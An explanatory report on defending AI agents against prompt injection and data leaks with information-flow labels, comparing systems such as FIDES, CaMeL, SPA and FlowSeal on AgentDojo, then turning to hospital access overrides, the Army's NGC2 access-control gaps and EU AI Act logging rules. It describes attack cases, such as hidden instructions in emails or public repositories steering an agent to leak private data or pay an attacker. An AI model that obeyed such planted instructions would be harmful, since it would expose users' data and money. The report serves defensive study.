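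| GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant | Checks labels behind an experimental switch, for selected GitHub tools only |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Includes a security module that developers can switch on |
| Gateway for servers without labels | Open-source prototype, with support for selected tools in Microsoft's Work IQ servers |
| The MCP standard | No agreed labels, though Microsoft plans to work on a proposal with the MCP community |

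GitHub's server labels material from public repositories "public, untrusted" and material from private ones "private, trusted". These labels are enough to stop an attack that researchers demonstrated about a year earlier, in which an outsider posts a request in a public repository and the agent answers it with data from a private one. Once the agent has read both, its context is untrusted and private, so it can't post publicly. If it works only with public repositories or only with private ones, it can finish its task without approval.

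Labels this simple wouldn't keep two private projects separate, because "private" doesn't specify who may read the material. Lists of permitted readers would, but they take more work. For every tool on a server without labels, the gateway needs a description of the tool's output, a function that calculates the output's labels, and a policy. Microsoft also suggests a shortcut that uses the descriptions MCP tools can already include. Software could always allow a tool that only reads from a closed system, block non-public input to any tool that reads from the open internet, and require approval for any tool that can destroy data.

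### When an agent has read too much

Labels only become stricter as an agent reads. Suppose Ines's assistant opens three documents in the same conversation:

| Document | Its readers | Who may receive what the assistant writes next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customer list | Ruth, Owen, Ines | Ruth, Owen, Ines |
| Incident report | Ruth, Ines | Ruth, Ines |
| Price list | Owen, Ines | Ines |

After the third document, the assistant can't write to anyone but Ines without approval, even about something unrelated to the documents. Integrity labels tighten faster, because one untrusted email makes the whole context untrusted. Under the trusted-action policy, the agent then can't take any consequential action by itself.

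Starting a new conversation would reset the label, but that is only safe if the agent keeps no notes from earlier conversations. Girrens and Wang built SPA for agents that do keep them. For example, an agent might save the details of an invoice on Monday and pay it on Tuesday. If the invoice contained an attacker's account number, the agent could still pay the attacker on Tuesday. SPA therefore saves each result together with its label. The planning model sees only a description of the stored result, and when a later request uses the result, SPA restores its label too.

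When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation has, FIDES puts the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The conversation keeps its old label because the data never enters it, and the model can pass the name to another tool without reading the contents. For example, if a user asks the agent to forward her three latest emails to a colleague, the model can request the emails, receive a name such as `#read_emails_0`, and pass that name to the messaging tool. The policy engine still checks the label of the emails' contents.

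Forwarding is easy because no model has to read the emails. To summarise them, FIDES sends the variable to a quarantined model, a separate model without access to tools. It stores the answer in another variable, whose label combines the labels of everything the quarantined model read. An attacker's instructions could still distort the summary, but they couldn't make the quarantined model send anything. Simon Willison proposed this split between two models in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern.

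With this method, Alex's agent could keep both emails in variables and have the quarantined model draft a reply from Marco's email alone. Because the reply would use none of Priya's figures, it would have the label {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could send it without approval.

Sometimes the main model has to know something about the contents to choose its next step. If Alex wants a calendar entry for any meeting that someone proposes by email, the agent has to find out whether an email contains such a proposal. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no. A policy may then let the main model see the answer, on the grounds that one bit can hardly contain an attacker's instructions.

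That argument is more convincing for integrity than for confidentiality. A one-bit answer to "Will Brenda's team close in February?" would reveal the secret. A series of short answers can reveal more, since 20 yes-or-no questions can distinguish about a million possibilities (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). A company that uses this exception for restricted data would need to limit the questions as well as the length of the answers.

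CaMeL, another design from 2025, also has a quarantined model, but it separates planning from data more strictly. According to Girrens and Wang, one model turns the user's request into a program before it has seen any tool results, and a quarantined model interprets the results without being able to change the program. In FIDES, by contrast, the main model may open a variable and change its plan, but doing so results in a stricter label. CaMeL gives each value "capabilities", which record where the data came from and who may receive it, and each tool has its own policy on them. These policies can express conditions that a simple comparison of labels can't, but someone has to write each one correctly.

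### Planning around the labels and approving exceptions

FIDES doesn't give the model the policies, so the model may open a variable unnecessarily and then be unable to finish the task. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, a version of FIDES that gives the model the policy of each tool and the current label of its context. Before opening a variable, the model has to give a reason and list the tool calls it plans to make afterwards.

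Prudentia can also prompt the user to endorse untrusted data, which means declaring it trusted. If an email lists ten tasks that each require a consequential action, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. This relies on her reading the email carefully enough to spot an instruction that doesn't belong there.

Declassification is the equivalent for confidentiality. Kolluri and colleagues deliberately left out a general version because whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation. They prefer to ask about each message, which seems right. If Ruth declassified the whole incident report so that her assistant could tell Owen when the supplier's service would resume, the assistant could later tell him how the attackers got in.

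Microsoft's prototype makes each question fairly specific, because the warning lists the people who would gain access to the text. OpenCTI's approval prompt is less informative, as it doesn't appear to show the sources' markings. However, the prototype's question goes to the agent's user, Alex, who may know whether Marco can have Priya's figures. For the supplier's report, the prototype has the same gap as OpenCTI's access requests. Nothing in it contacts the source, so the software enforces the label on an outside document only until the recipient clicks "approve".

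### Security and completed tasks on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a widely used test of prompt injection. It has 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings (office work, travel, banking and the chat program Slack), along with attacks hidden in the data the agent reads. It measures how many tasks an agent completes and how many attacks succeed.

Costa and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o. The policies were variants of the trusted-action and permitted-flow rules, and the basic agent had labels but no hidden variables. Tasks completed are averages over the four settings, without attacks:

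| Agent | Tasks completed, policies off | Tasks completed, policies on | Successful attacks, policies off | Successful attacks, policies on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic agent | 84% | 42% | 152 | 0 |
| FIDES | 61% | 50% | 21 | 0 |

The policies stopped every attack but halved the number of tasks that the basic agent completed. Hidden variables recovered some of the loss. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the basic agent grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Some of the remaining failures were intentional, because several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

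The experiment provides limited evidence about sharing labels for two reasons. The researchers treated a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, but a company doesn't have a list of future attacks. They also created hidden variables only for untrusted data, not for confidential data, so the results don't measure how well variables keep reader lists from shrinking.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair to information-flow control, because an ordinary agent in a sensitive job would ask for approval before every consequential action. They therefore counted the tasks each agent completed without any approval. With o3-mini, the basic agent completed 24.3%, the basic agent with labels 35.5%, FIDES 50.1% and Prudentia 59.1%. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8 over the whole benchmark) but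 completed slightly fewer tasks. By this measure the labels save people work, but if a company already lets its agents act without approval, adding labels would only reduce the number of tasks they complete.

A different policy can also reduce the loss. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, record which messages and tool results could have influenced each action and check that history against written rules. They used their system, FORGE, to compare the FIDES policy with a provenance policy of their own. The provenance policy checks whether the user requested the action and whether its target comes from an acceptable source. All the runs in the table used GPT-4o and repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which is a simple defence in itself:

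| Additional defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Model selects the permitted tools in advance | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FIDES policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| Provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The provenance policy was about as secure and let the agent complete nearly twice as many tasks, because the agent could still do what the user asked after reading an untrusted page. The 33.2% measures only FIDES's policy, which Palumbo and colleagues applied to AgentDojo's standard agent, apparently without hidden variables, so the closest figure in the earlier experiment is the basic agent's 42%. The provenance policy gains much of its advantage by relying on the user's request. That protects against outsiders, but a sharing label restricts what Ruth herself may request,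 so her company would still need to check who may read the data.

Newer results show a similar drop in completed tasks. In August 2026, Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4 nano, a small model. SPA writes a complete plan before it runs any tool, and with this planning alone, only 0.4% of attacks succeeded. Turning on information-flow control reduced this to zero, but completed tasks fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. The check rejected about half of all plans, usually because they passed the output of an untrusted tool to one that required trusted input. In a version of the benchmark that spreads each task over several requests, completed tasks fell from 62.5% to 35.3%.

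Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, used stronger models: Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT 5.4. In their system, ELBA, the agent writes small programs in the language Haskell. A type checker rejects programs that use forbidden operations, and an existing library tracks the labels while the program runs. They compared ELBA with CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks:

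| | Tasks completed without policies | Tasks completed with policies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CaMeL | 13 to 17 | 4 to 6 |
| ELBA | 14 to 18 | 8 to 10 |

All four models resisted every standard attack even without policies, so these attacks no longer show whether current models need a defence. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated a worst case, in which any part of the agent that read an attacker's text obeyed it. In this simulation, 16% to 42% of attacks succeeded without policies, depending on the model, and none succeeded with them. However, the policies reduced the share of tasks the agents completed from 67–76% to 40–48%. The value of the policies therefore depends on how likely someone is to find an attack that works on the newest models.

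### Leaks without a prompt injection

AgentDojo mostly tests whether outsiders can take control of an agent, but someone who wants restricted information may just ask for it in a way that looks like normal work. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues tested this in September 2026 with an agent that holds one person's private records and deals with others on that person's behalf. In one attack, the outsider presents the request as a contribution to a shared document. Against this attack, an agent whose prompt prescribed a strict procedure for checking identity and consent leaked 52.2% of the sensitive items, apparently because it didn't recognise the task as a request for information.

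Their own defence, FlowSeal, reduced this to 0.5%. The agent used DeepSeek-V3.2 in both cases. FlowSeal labels each record with its owner and tracks which records the agent has read. Software intercepts every attempt to write or share something, whether or not the agent has identified a privacy risk. If the recipient is neither trusted nor banned, a separate model receives the protected records and the proposed text, and returns only "safe" or "blocked".

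This is called automatic declassification, and it allows harmless messages that strict labels would block. For example, an agent that has read Priya's figures could still tell Marco that it will reply on Friday, because that sentence reveals nothing about them. Shim and colleagues measured the effect of this step by replacing the second model with fixed rules. When the software blocked every message to an unknown recipient, the agent completed none of its ordinary tasks. When it released every such message, the agent completed 79.4% of them but leaked 24.9% of the sensitive items. With the second model, the agent completed 72.4% of the tasks and leaked 0.5% of the sensitive items.

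The drawback is that the final decision again depends on a model. Shim and colleagues prove that no protected record can reach an unauthorised recipient unless the second model wrongly outputs "safe", but every leak they would worry about falls under that exception. The second model's task is easier than that of the agents in the role experiments, because it compares two texts and never exchanges messages with the attacker. Across all the attacks, FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of the sensitive items, which is a good result but not a guarantee.

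FlowSeal also lets the agent ask the owner of the records for permission, which is closer to originator control than asking the user, as Microsoft's system does. But the agent often didn't ask. In a test where the owner was willing to consent, the agent using FlowSeal delivered 32.7% of the requested items, while agents with four other defences delivered between 61% and 86%.

### What "deterministic" assumes

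Microsoft calls its checks deterministic, meaning that the policy engine always makes the same decision given the same labels, policy and facts about the recipients. No wording in an email can change that decision, which is an advantage over the models that had to judge access themselves. But the decision can still be wrong if the labels, policy or facts about the recipients are wrong.

The labels have to be correct. The sender and recipients of an email are a reasonable guide to who may read it, but a label based only on them would omit restrictions in the text, such as the line that limits the supplier's report to the incident response team. GitHub's server treats everything in a private repository as trusted, presumably including a stranger's text that an employee pasted there.

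The software also has to check every tool through which data can leave, which the experimental version of Copilot CLI doesn't do yet. Palumbo and colleagues make this a condition of their guarantee. They also describe a gap in their own deployment, which checked tool calls but not the agent's final written answer. All the attacks that still had an effect under their policies went through that answer.

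Finally, the policies have to express what the organisation wants. Girrens and Wang warn that a wrong policy can allow unsafe actions as well as block safe ones. Palumbo and colleagues can use a language model to translate written rules into formal ones, but they do not guarantee the translation and advise people to check it before use.

Some leaks remain even if all of this is right. FIDES tracks the data in a tool call, but not what an observer can infer from seeing that the agent made the call. Suppose a manager's agent reads the restructuring plan and cancels the room bookings of every team that will close. The cancellations contain none of the plan's text, but Brenda can see that her team's booking is gone. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would mostly prevent an agent from changing anything public after reading anything secret. SPA covers such decisions by giving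 each step in a plan the label of the conditions that led to it, which may be partly why it rejects so many plans.

Reader lists don't prevent aggregation either. Brenda is on the lists of all three documents that together reveal her team's closure, so the software would correctly let her have an answer that combines them.

FIDES also normally treats a reply to its own user as harmless. If Ruth copied her summary into an email to Owen, the label would not carry over unless her mail program could read it too.

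## Hospital records: emergency override and log review

Most of the systems described so far refuse requests in case of doubt. For Owen, a wrong refusal means an incomplete answer or a delay, but in a hospital it can injure a patient. Hospitals therefore let staff override the access rules and review the overrides afterwards. *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a Norwegian master's thesis on access to patient records, contrasts health care with other safety-critical systems. When there is doubt, health care permits access, while systems for railway signals or nuclear plants usually deny it, as Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

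### A patient on the wrong ward

Suppose a hospital lets doctors read only the records of patients in their own department. Nadia, an orthopaedic surgeon on night duty, gets a call from the cardiology ward, where a patient has fallen and broken his hip. Before she operates, she needs to know whether he takes a blood thinner. Nobody has transferred him to orthopaedics yet, so the RBAC rule blocks her from opening his record, as the administrator configured it to do.

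Yeng, Nweke and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, warn that blocking legitimate access can make patients' conditions worse and even lead to deaths. It is hard to find out how often this happens. Hystad summarizes a 2008 survey in which Andresen and Aasland found that 26.5% of 395 doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers had been unable to do a task because they lacked access, but the survey didn't measure harm to patients.

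In the same survey, 17.6% admitted that they had read a patient's record at least once without a professional reason. The permissions therefore blocked some legitimate work while still allowing people to read records out of curiosity. Widening every role would have made that work easier but exposed more records to this kind of misuse.

### How an emergency override works

An emergency override, often called "break the glass", gives Nadia access that her role doesn't. The details vary between systems, but the usual sequence is:

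1. The system warns her that she has no ordinary access to this patient and that it will log what she does.
2. She gives a reason, either from a menu or in her own words. Some systems also ask for her password again.
3. The system opens the record for a limited time. Some open only one part, so she has to repeat the procedure to see another.
4. The system writes the override to an access log.
5. Someone later checks whether the reason was genuine and follows up clear misuse as a data breach.

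Software can do the first four steps, but a person usually has to do the last. The override is narrower than the exception that let CISA's acting director use ChatGPT, because it covers one patient and expires.

An ordinary log entry records the viewer, the action, the time and the patient record, according to *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care*. Kjernejournal's *Logging* describes log entries for Norway's national summary care record that also include the reader's role and organisation and the type of information. Such an entry would show that an orthopaedic surgeon opened the patient's medication list at 2:14 a.m., but not that the patient had a broken hip, so the reviewer depends heavily on the reason Nadia gave.

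A hospital could also limit how much an override reveals. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) proposes software that infers the type of emergency and releases only the smallest set of records relevant to it. Nadia might get the medication list and blood tests but not old psychiatric notes. This protects privacy, but if the software misjudges what is relevant, Nadia is again blocked from seeing information she needs. For example, the psychiatric notes might mention an antidepressant that increases bleeding.

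Estonia uses a fixed list instead. Patients there can close their records to health professionals, except for "time-critical" data such as allergies, procedures from the past month and the last hospital stay, according to *Nationwide citizen access to their health data*, a comparison of Denmark, Estonia and Australia. With a fixed list, nobody has to guess about the emergency, but the list can't cover everything a doctor might need.

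### What US law requires

The main US law on medical privacy is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). Its "minimum necessary" standard requires hospitals and insurers to limit the health information they use, request or disclose to what the purpose calls for. The standard does not apply when one provider requests information from another, or sends it to another, for treatment.

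The exception doesn't cover a hospital's internal use of its own records. But HHS, the US health department, allows hospitals to write role-based policies that give staff access to entire records for treatment. So Nadia's hospital could probably have given its surgeons much broader access without breaking the standard. In 2016 a federal advisory committee reviewed the standard and recommended no change to the treatment exception, though it wanted organisations to adopt criteria and a procedure for deciding what is necessary (NCVHS, 2016).

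HIPAA's technical rules, in eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*, require a procedure for obtaining necessary records in an emergency, but they don't require a break-the-glass button. They also require a unique name or number for each user, and audit controls that "record and examine" activity. They don't set a minimum share of the log that a hospital has to examine.

The same rules limit access to "persons or software programs" that have been granted rights, so a hospital can give an AI assistant rights of its own. The rules don't specify whose identity the assistant should use when it reads a record for a doctor. If it used Nadia's, a reviewer couldn't tell which records she had opened and which the assistant had opened while looking for something else. Logging both identities would solve this.

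### Exceptions as routine in Norway

Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital record system that relied heavily on exceptions. The system had an emergency override for real emergencies and a general exception for legitimate work that the access rules hadn't anticipated. In DIPS, another Norwegian system, staff can use the general exception when, for instance, a patient phones with a question or another department asks for advice.

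Hystad, citing Rostad's later doctoral thesis, reports that staff at eight hospitals used the general exception 54,096 times in one month (17% of all accesses) and the emergency override 67 times (0.07%). These percentages can't have the same denominator, because if 54,096 is 17% of the total, the total is about 318,000, and 67 is only 0.02% of that. By these counts, staff used the general exception about 800 times as often as the emergency override.

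Emergencies were therefore a tiny part of the problem. Rostad and Edsberg concluded that staff used the exceptions too often and too widely to count as exceptions. They also thought it infeasible to search the log for misuse, because it was huge and many of the recorded reasons were uninformative or came from a menu. When staff routinely use an exception, its use is hardly suspicious. A nurse who looks up her neighbour and picks "enquiry from the patient" leaves the same log entry as a colleague who really took a patient's call.

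Warnings also lose their effect. Hystad describes a project at Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, where the general exception accounted for about 15% of opened documents. A third of the people who used it most didn't deliberately choose a reason from the menu. The project interviewed 17 frequent users. About half found the procedure irritating, and the rest thought people got used to it.

The hospital logged more than a million record lookups in October 2010. If 15% of them used the exception, and a reviewer needed one minute for each (an illustrative figure), the review would take 2,500 hours, or about 16 people working full-time for a month. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a Norwegian simulation study, also found that a complete review would be unfeasible at a large hospital and that reviewing even a few percent would be a very large job.

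Better access rules would reduce exceptions. Rostad and Edsberg used the informative reasons in the log to work out which ordinary permissions were missing. In her doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), Rostad argued for fitting access to the process of care. Norway's standard for patient records does this by linking access to decisions about treatment. If a surgeon decides that a patient should have a check-up in a year, that decision gives the doctor who performs the check-up access to the record. Similarly, a nurse's request for an orthopaedic assessment could give Nadia access, and she would need the override only if nobody had time to enter the request.

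In practice this has only partly worked. Sørlandet Hospital introduced decision-based access in 2012, but the software didn't fit everyone's work and staff complained about the frequent exceptions. The hospital responded by granting broader access than it had planned. Hystad's 2014 study of users and administrators still found extensive use of exceptions and no systematic review of the logs.

### False alarms for each true case

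Software can reduce the number of log entries that people have to read. In *Explanation-Based Auditing*, Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) proposed searching hospital data for a reason for each access, such as an appointment between the patient and the doctor, so that reviewers could concentrate on accesses that had no such explanation. The method could explain over 94% of accesses, according to *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross Provider Health Data* (2026).

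The remaining 6% can still be a large number of accesses. The University of Michigan Health System collected more than 4 million access log records in one week, so if the 94% applied to all of them, about 240,000 would remain unexplained. Most would presumably be legitimate accesses for which the data lacked the right link. An explained access can also be improper, for example if a doctor who has an appointment with a patient reads that patient's unrelated psychiatric history out of curiosity.

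A detector that flags suspicious accesses faces a similar difficulty, because improper access is rare compared with ordinary work. Let p be the share of accesses that are improper, d the share of improper accesses that the detector flags, and f the share of proper accesses that it flags by mistake. Then:

false alarms per true case = f(1 − p) / (d × p)

Michigan's 4 million log records a week come to about 570,000 a day. For simplicity, the table treats each record as one access. Its other figures are illustrative, including the assumptions that the detector catches 90% of improper accesses and that a reviewer needs five minutes per alarm.

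| Improper accesses | Proper accesses flagged by mistake | True cases flagged per day | False alarms per day | False alarms per true case | Hours of review per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 513 | 5,694 | 11 | 517 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 51 | 5,699 | 111 | 479 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 51 | 570 | 11 | 52 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 51 | 57 | 1.1 | 9 |

In the second row, if a detector correctly clears 99% of proper accesses, reviewing its alarms would still take about 60 people every day, and fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be genuine. To get roughly one false alarm per true case, the hospital needs a false alarm rate about as low as the rate of improper access.

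This is also why test results can mislead. Yeng and colleagues report that their best classifiers reached a precision of 0.998 on simulated logs, which means two in every thousand alarms were false. Precision depends on how common misuse is in the data, so the same error rates would give lower precision in a hospital where misuse was rarer than in the simulation.

A hospital can keep the list of lookups to review short by setting a high threshold for suspicious activity. In a pilot at Oslo University Hospital, described by Hystad, software scored about 7.3 million record lookups for unusual patterns. Of these, 150 scored especially high, and department heads followed up 29. That workload is manageable, but the pilot's figures don't show how much misuse the software missed. If one lookup in 10,000 had been improper, the list of 150 could have included at most about a fifth of the 730 improper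 lookups.

Without such software, hospitals mostly check samples of the access logs, lookups of well-known people, and cases where a patient asks for a review. An employee who looks up an ordinary neighbour therefore runs little risk of being caught.

### An email on the same night

Detection is more useful if it changes what people do next. In *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022) tested email warnings at a large US academic medical centre. From January to July 2018, the centre's monitoring system flagged 444 employees who had opened the record of a patient they weren't treating and had no permission to see. About half received an email that night saying that the system had identified the access and that unauthorised access violates privacy. The others weren't contacted during the trial.

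| | Email warning | No warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Further unauthorised accesses | 4 | 326 |

The difference is very large, and a warning takes almost no effort to send. Most of the repeat accesses were to the same patient's record (313 of the 326 in the group without a warning, and all four in the warned group). This suggests that many employees were checking on a particular person, perhaps a relative or colleague, rather than browsing at random.

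The paper's title calls the trial nonrandomized, but the text says the centre randomly selected who got the email. The description of the statistics includes a sentence about hospitals' Medicaid costs, which seems to belong to a different study. Culbertson worked for Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records. None of this easily explains the gap between 2% and 40%, but it would be good for another hospital to repeat the trial.

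The results also come from one centre over seven months, and employees who received the warning late in the trial had little time to offend again. The centre suspended disciplinary action until the trial ended, so the trial compared a warning with no response and can't show whether an email works better than a conversation with a manager. It also didn't measure misuse that the monitoring system failed to flag, including any by employees who became more careful after the warning.

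Jiang and colleagues report that all the unauthorised accesses they counted later proved to be real breaches. With a less accurate detector, the same policy could do harm. In the second row of the earlier table, the hospital would send 111 unjustified warnings, many to people like Nadia, for each justified one. Some staff already avoid records because of the log. In Andresen and Aasland's survey, 5.1% had at least once not read something they should have read because the system would record it. In a 2011 survey of 264 staff at Oslo University Hospital, 14.7% agreed at least partly that the thought of the log had stopped them from reading something they should have. Warning too freely could therefore keep staff from seeing information they need, which is the danger the override was meant to remove. When the evidence is weak, a neutral question, such as whether the employee was treating this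 patient, might be safer than an accusation.

### Asking the patient

Patients can help review the logs. A patient may recognise a name as her former husband's new partner, a connection hospital software would be unlikely to detect. In Norway, patients can now see online who has worked on selected documents in their records, according to the University Hospital of North Norway's page *Access to patient records*. Denmark, Estonia and Australia also let patients see their logs.

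Denmark sends patients a letter when a general practitioner or specialist opens their record without a treatment relation to them. Software infers the relation from hospital admissions, payments to general practitioners and referrals to specialists. Auditors also check random samples of the logs and find a small number of abuses each year, a few of them serious enough to lead to a sentence.

The letters divide the work among many people, each with only a few entries to check. They can still produce false alarms, since a doctor may have given advice on a case without a referral. A patient who was unconscious when Nadia opened his record may not know that she treated him, so he would need to see her reason as well as her name.

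## Access logs in an Army prototype and in the EU AI Act

Hospitals can review emergency overrides because their systems have access rules and log each override. In September 2025 the US Army official who had to authorise a prototype of the Army's new command system concluded that it had neither access rules nor a log. The system, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders so that many applications and AI tools can use the same data. The official was Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer. *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (Stone, 2025) quotes Chiulli's internal memo of 5 September: "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing."

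### The memo and the replies

According to the memo, any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance or need. dev.ua's *US Army finds critical cyber threats in Anduril and Palantir's NGC2* lists the lack of role-based access control among the findings. NGC2 also kept no log of what users did. Chiulli could not verify the software, and outside companies' applications ran on the platform without an Army security assessment. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 possible flaws still to be assessed. Chiulli wanted the Army to treat the platform as "very high risk" because an adversary could probably gain lasting access without anyone noticing.

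Breaking Defense obtained the memo first. Its report, Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, quotes Chiulli's complaint about "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight. The dangers Chiulli named included data spillage, the military term for restricted information turning up where it isn't allowed.

Anduril, the defence company that led the work under a $100 million contract, replied that the memo was an outdated snapshot and that it had already addressed the concerns in the normal course of development. Its partner Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in the Palantir platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said in a statement that the Army's process had helped the vendor sort the vulnerabilities by urgency and put mitigations in place (Collins,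 2025, *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*). He then told Stone that many issues had taken days or weeks to fix and that he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities. Army officials added that an exercise planned for 15 September went ahead on time.

These replies mostly concern flaws in code. Palantir's platform could have no such flaws and still let every user read everything, if it was configured that way. It is also unclear from Garciga's remark about one remaining application what happened to the access rules. The ten days between the memo and the exercise were enough to patch software and perhaps to turn on logging, but working out which soldiers in a division of many thousands need which data presumably takes longer. In October 2025 Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, who oversees the Army's networks, still spoke of attribute-based access control as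 something the Army wanted to achieve, and asked how to "tag, and label that data" to protect it as it moves (GovCIO Media, *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*). He was speaking about Army data in general, so this is only weak evidence about the prototype.

### NGC2 in 2026

The Army has since expanded the programme quickly. In June 2026 it chose Anduril, together with Palantir and a smaller company, Raft, to lead the data layer that all units will share (U.S. Army, *Army and industry align on common data baseline*, 2026). Lockheed Martin had been testing a parallel system with another division and will now help install Anduril's layer there (DefenseScoop, *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline*). A mistake in that layer's access rules could therefore affect the whole Army rather than one division.

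After a large exercise in the Mojave Desert in July, the Army declared the prototype phase over and NGC2 ready to scale (U.S. Army, *Army leaders*, 2026). III Armored Corps was receiving a basic version by September (Lawrence, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*, 2026). In October the Army was delivering the software to I Corps, which covers the Indo-Pacific. It had also given Anduril a contract worth up to $1.8 billion for the data layer and nine other companies $93.6 million for applications (Military Times, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*, 2026).

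The long-term plan is vaguer. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), an audit for Congress, found a tentative goal of equipping 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, but no detailed schedule of units after 2027 and no estimate of the total cost. Sources also differ on the budget request for fiscal 2027. Ceder (2026), in *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*, gives $904 million for research, development and scaling, while Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) gives $4 billion. The larger figure may include more of the radios and computers.

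According to Axios, an Army official said that every application on the platform now goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before soldiers use it. During recent testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and quarantined it automatically. These measures address Chiulli's complaint about unverified software. No account published in 2026 establishes whether NGC2 now checks a user's role and clearance, or logs what each user reads. The Army may have fixed both problems and have good reasons not to publish the details.

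Soldiers had to type long passwords repeatedly, in combat gloves and in moving vehicles, so commanders got the vendors to require only one login. If a crew then shared one tablet, a future log would record every entry under the name of whoever had logged in that morning.

### Why the two gaps make each other worse

Suppose 3,000 people have accounts on a command system, 40 of them need the plan for a river crossing, and the plan leaks. The table shows whom an investigator has to question:

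| | With an access log | Without an access log |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With a role check | Those of the 40 who opened the plan | All 40 |
| Without a role check | Everyone among the 3,000 who opened the plan | All 3,000 |

A role check limits how many people could have leaked the plan, and a log shows which of them opened it. An investigator with only one of these controls still has somewhere to start. The prototype that Chiulli described has neither (the bottom right cell), so someone with a single stolen login could open everything without being logged.

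Each control is also harder to build without the other. If the system never refuses anyone, the log contains no refusals, and a reviewer can't tell from it whether people looked at information out of curiosity or need, as happened with the hospitals' routine exceptions. The reviewer would have to find out separately what each person's job was that day. Without a log, an administrator has little information to use when writing the roles, whereas Rostad and Edsberg could look for missing permissions in a hospital's log.

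AI tools widen the gap further, because an assistant with access to everything can draw on any of it for a single answer. Without a log, neither the person who receives the answer nor an investigator may be able to tell which documents it came from.

### Articles 12, 19 and 26(6)

The EU's AI Act requires logging for some AI systems. It would not cover NGC2 even if a European army bought it, because Article 2(3) excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the Act's text with this year's changes.

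The logging duty applies only to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as identifying people at a distance by their faces, selecting job applicants, grading students and keeping the power supply safe. Annex I covers products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as machinery and medical devices.

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events relevant to three purposes, listed in the European Commission's *Article 12*: identifying when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, helping the provider monitor it after the sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use. The provider is whoever develops the system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

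| Article | Who has the duty | Duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | Provider | Build a system that can log relevant events automatically |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

The EU AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months and for a period that suits the system's purpose, though other laws, particularly data protection law, can change this period. Banks and other regulated financial firms keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires. Each party is responsible only for logs under its own control, so a hospital that runs a diagnostic system on its own servers would keep those logs, while the provider would keep the logs on its cloud service. The contract should probably state who keeps which logs.

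The EU AI Act sets minimum log contents for one kind of system, remote biometric identification. These logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. They are fairly close to access logs, but the Act does not require them to record who ordered the search or who received the result.

### The postponed dates

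None of these logging duties applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026 for Annex III systems and August 2027 for products under Annex I, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation, postponed both dates. National Law Review reports that it entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the first deadline. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

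Older systems get more time, and some may never have to comply. If a company puts a hiring system on the market in November 2027, before the deadline, the logging duties will apply only if the system's design changes significantly after the deadline. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

### What the articles leave out

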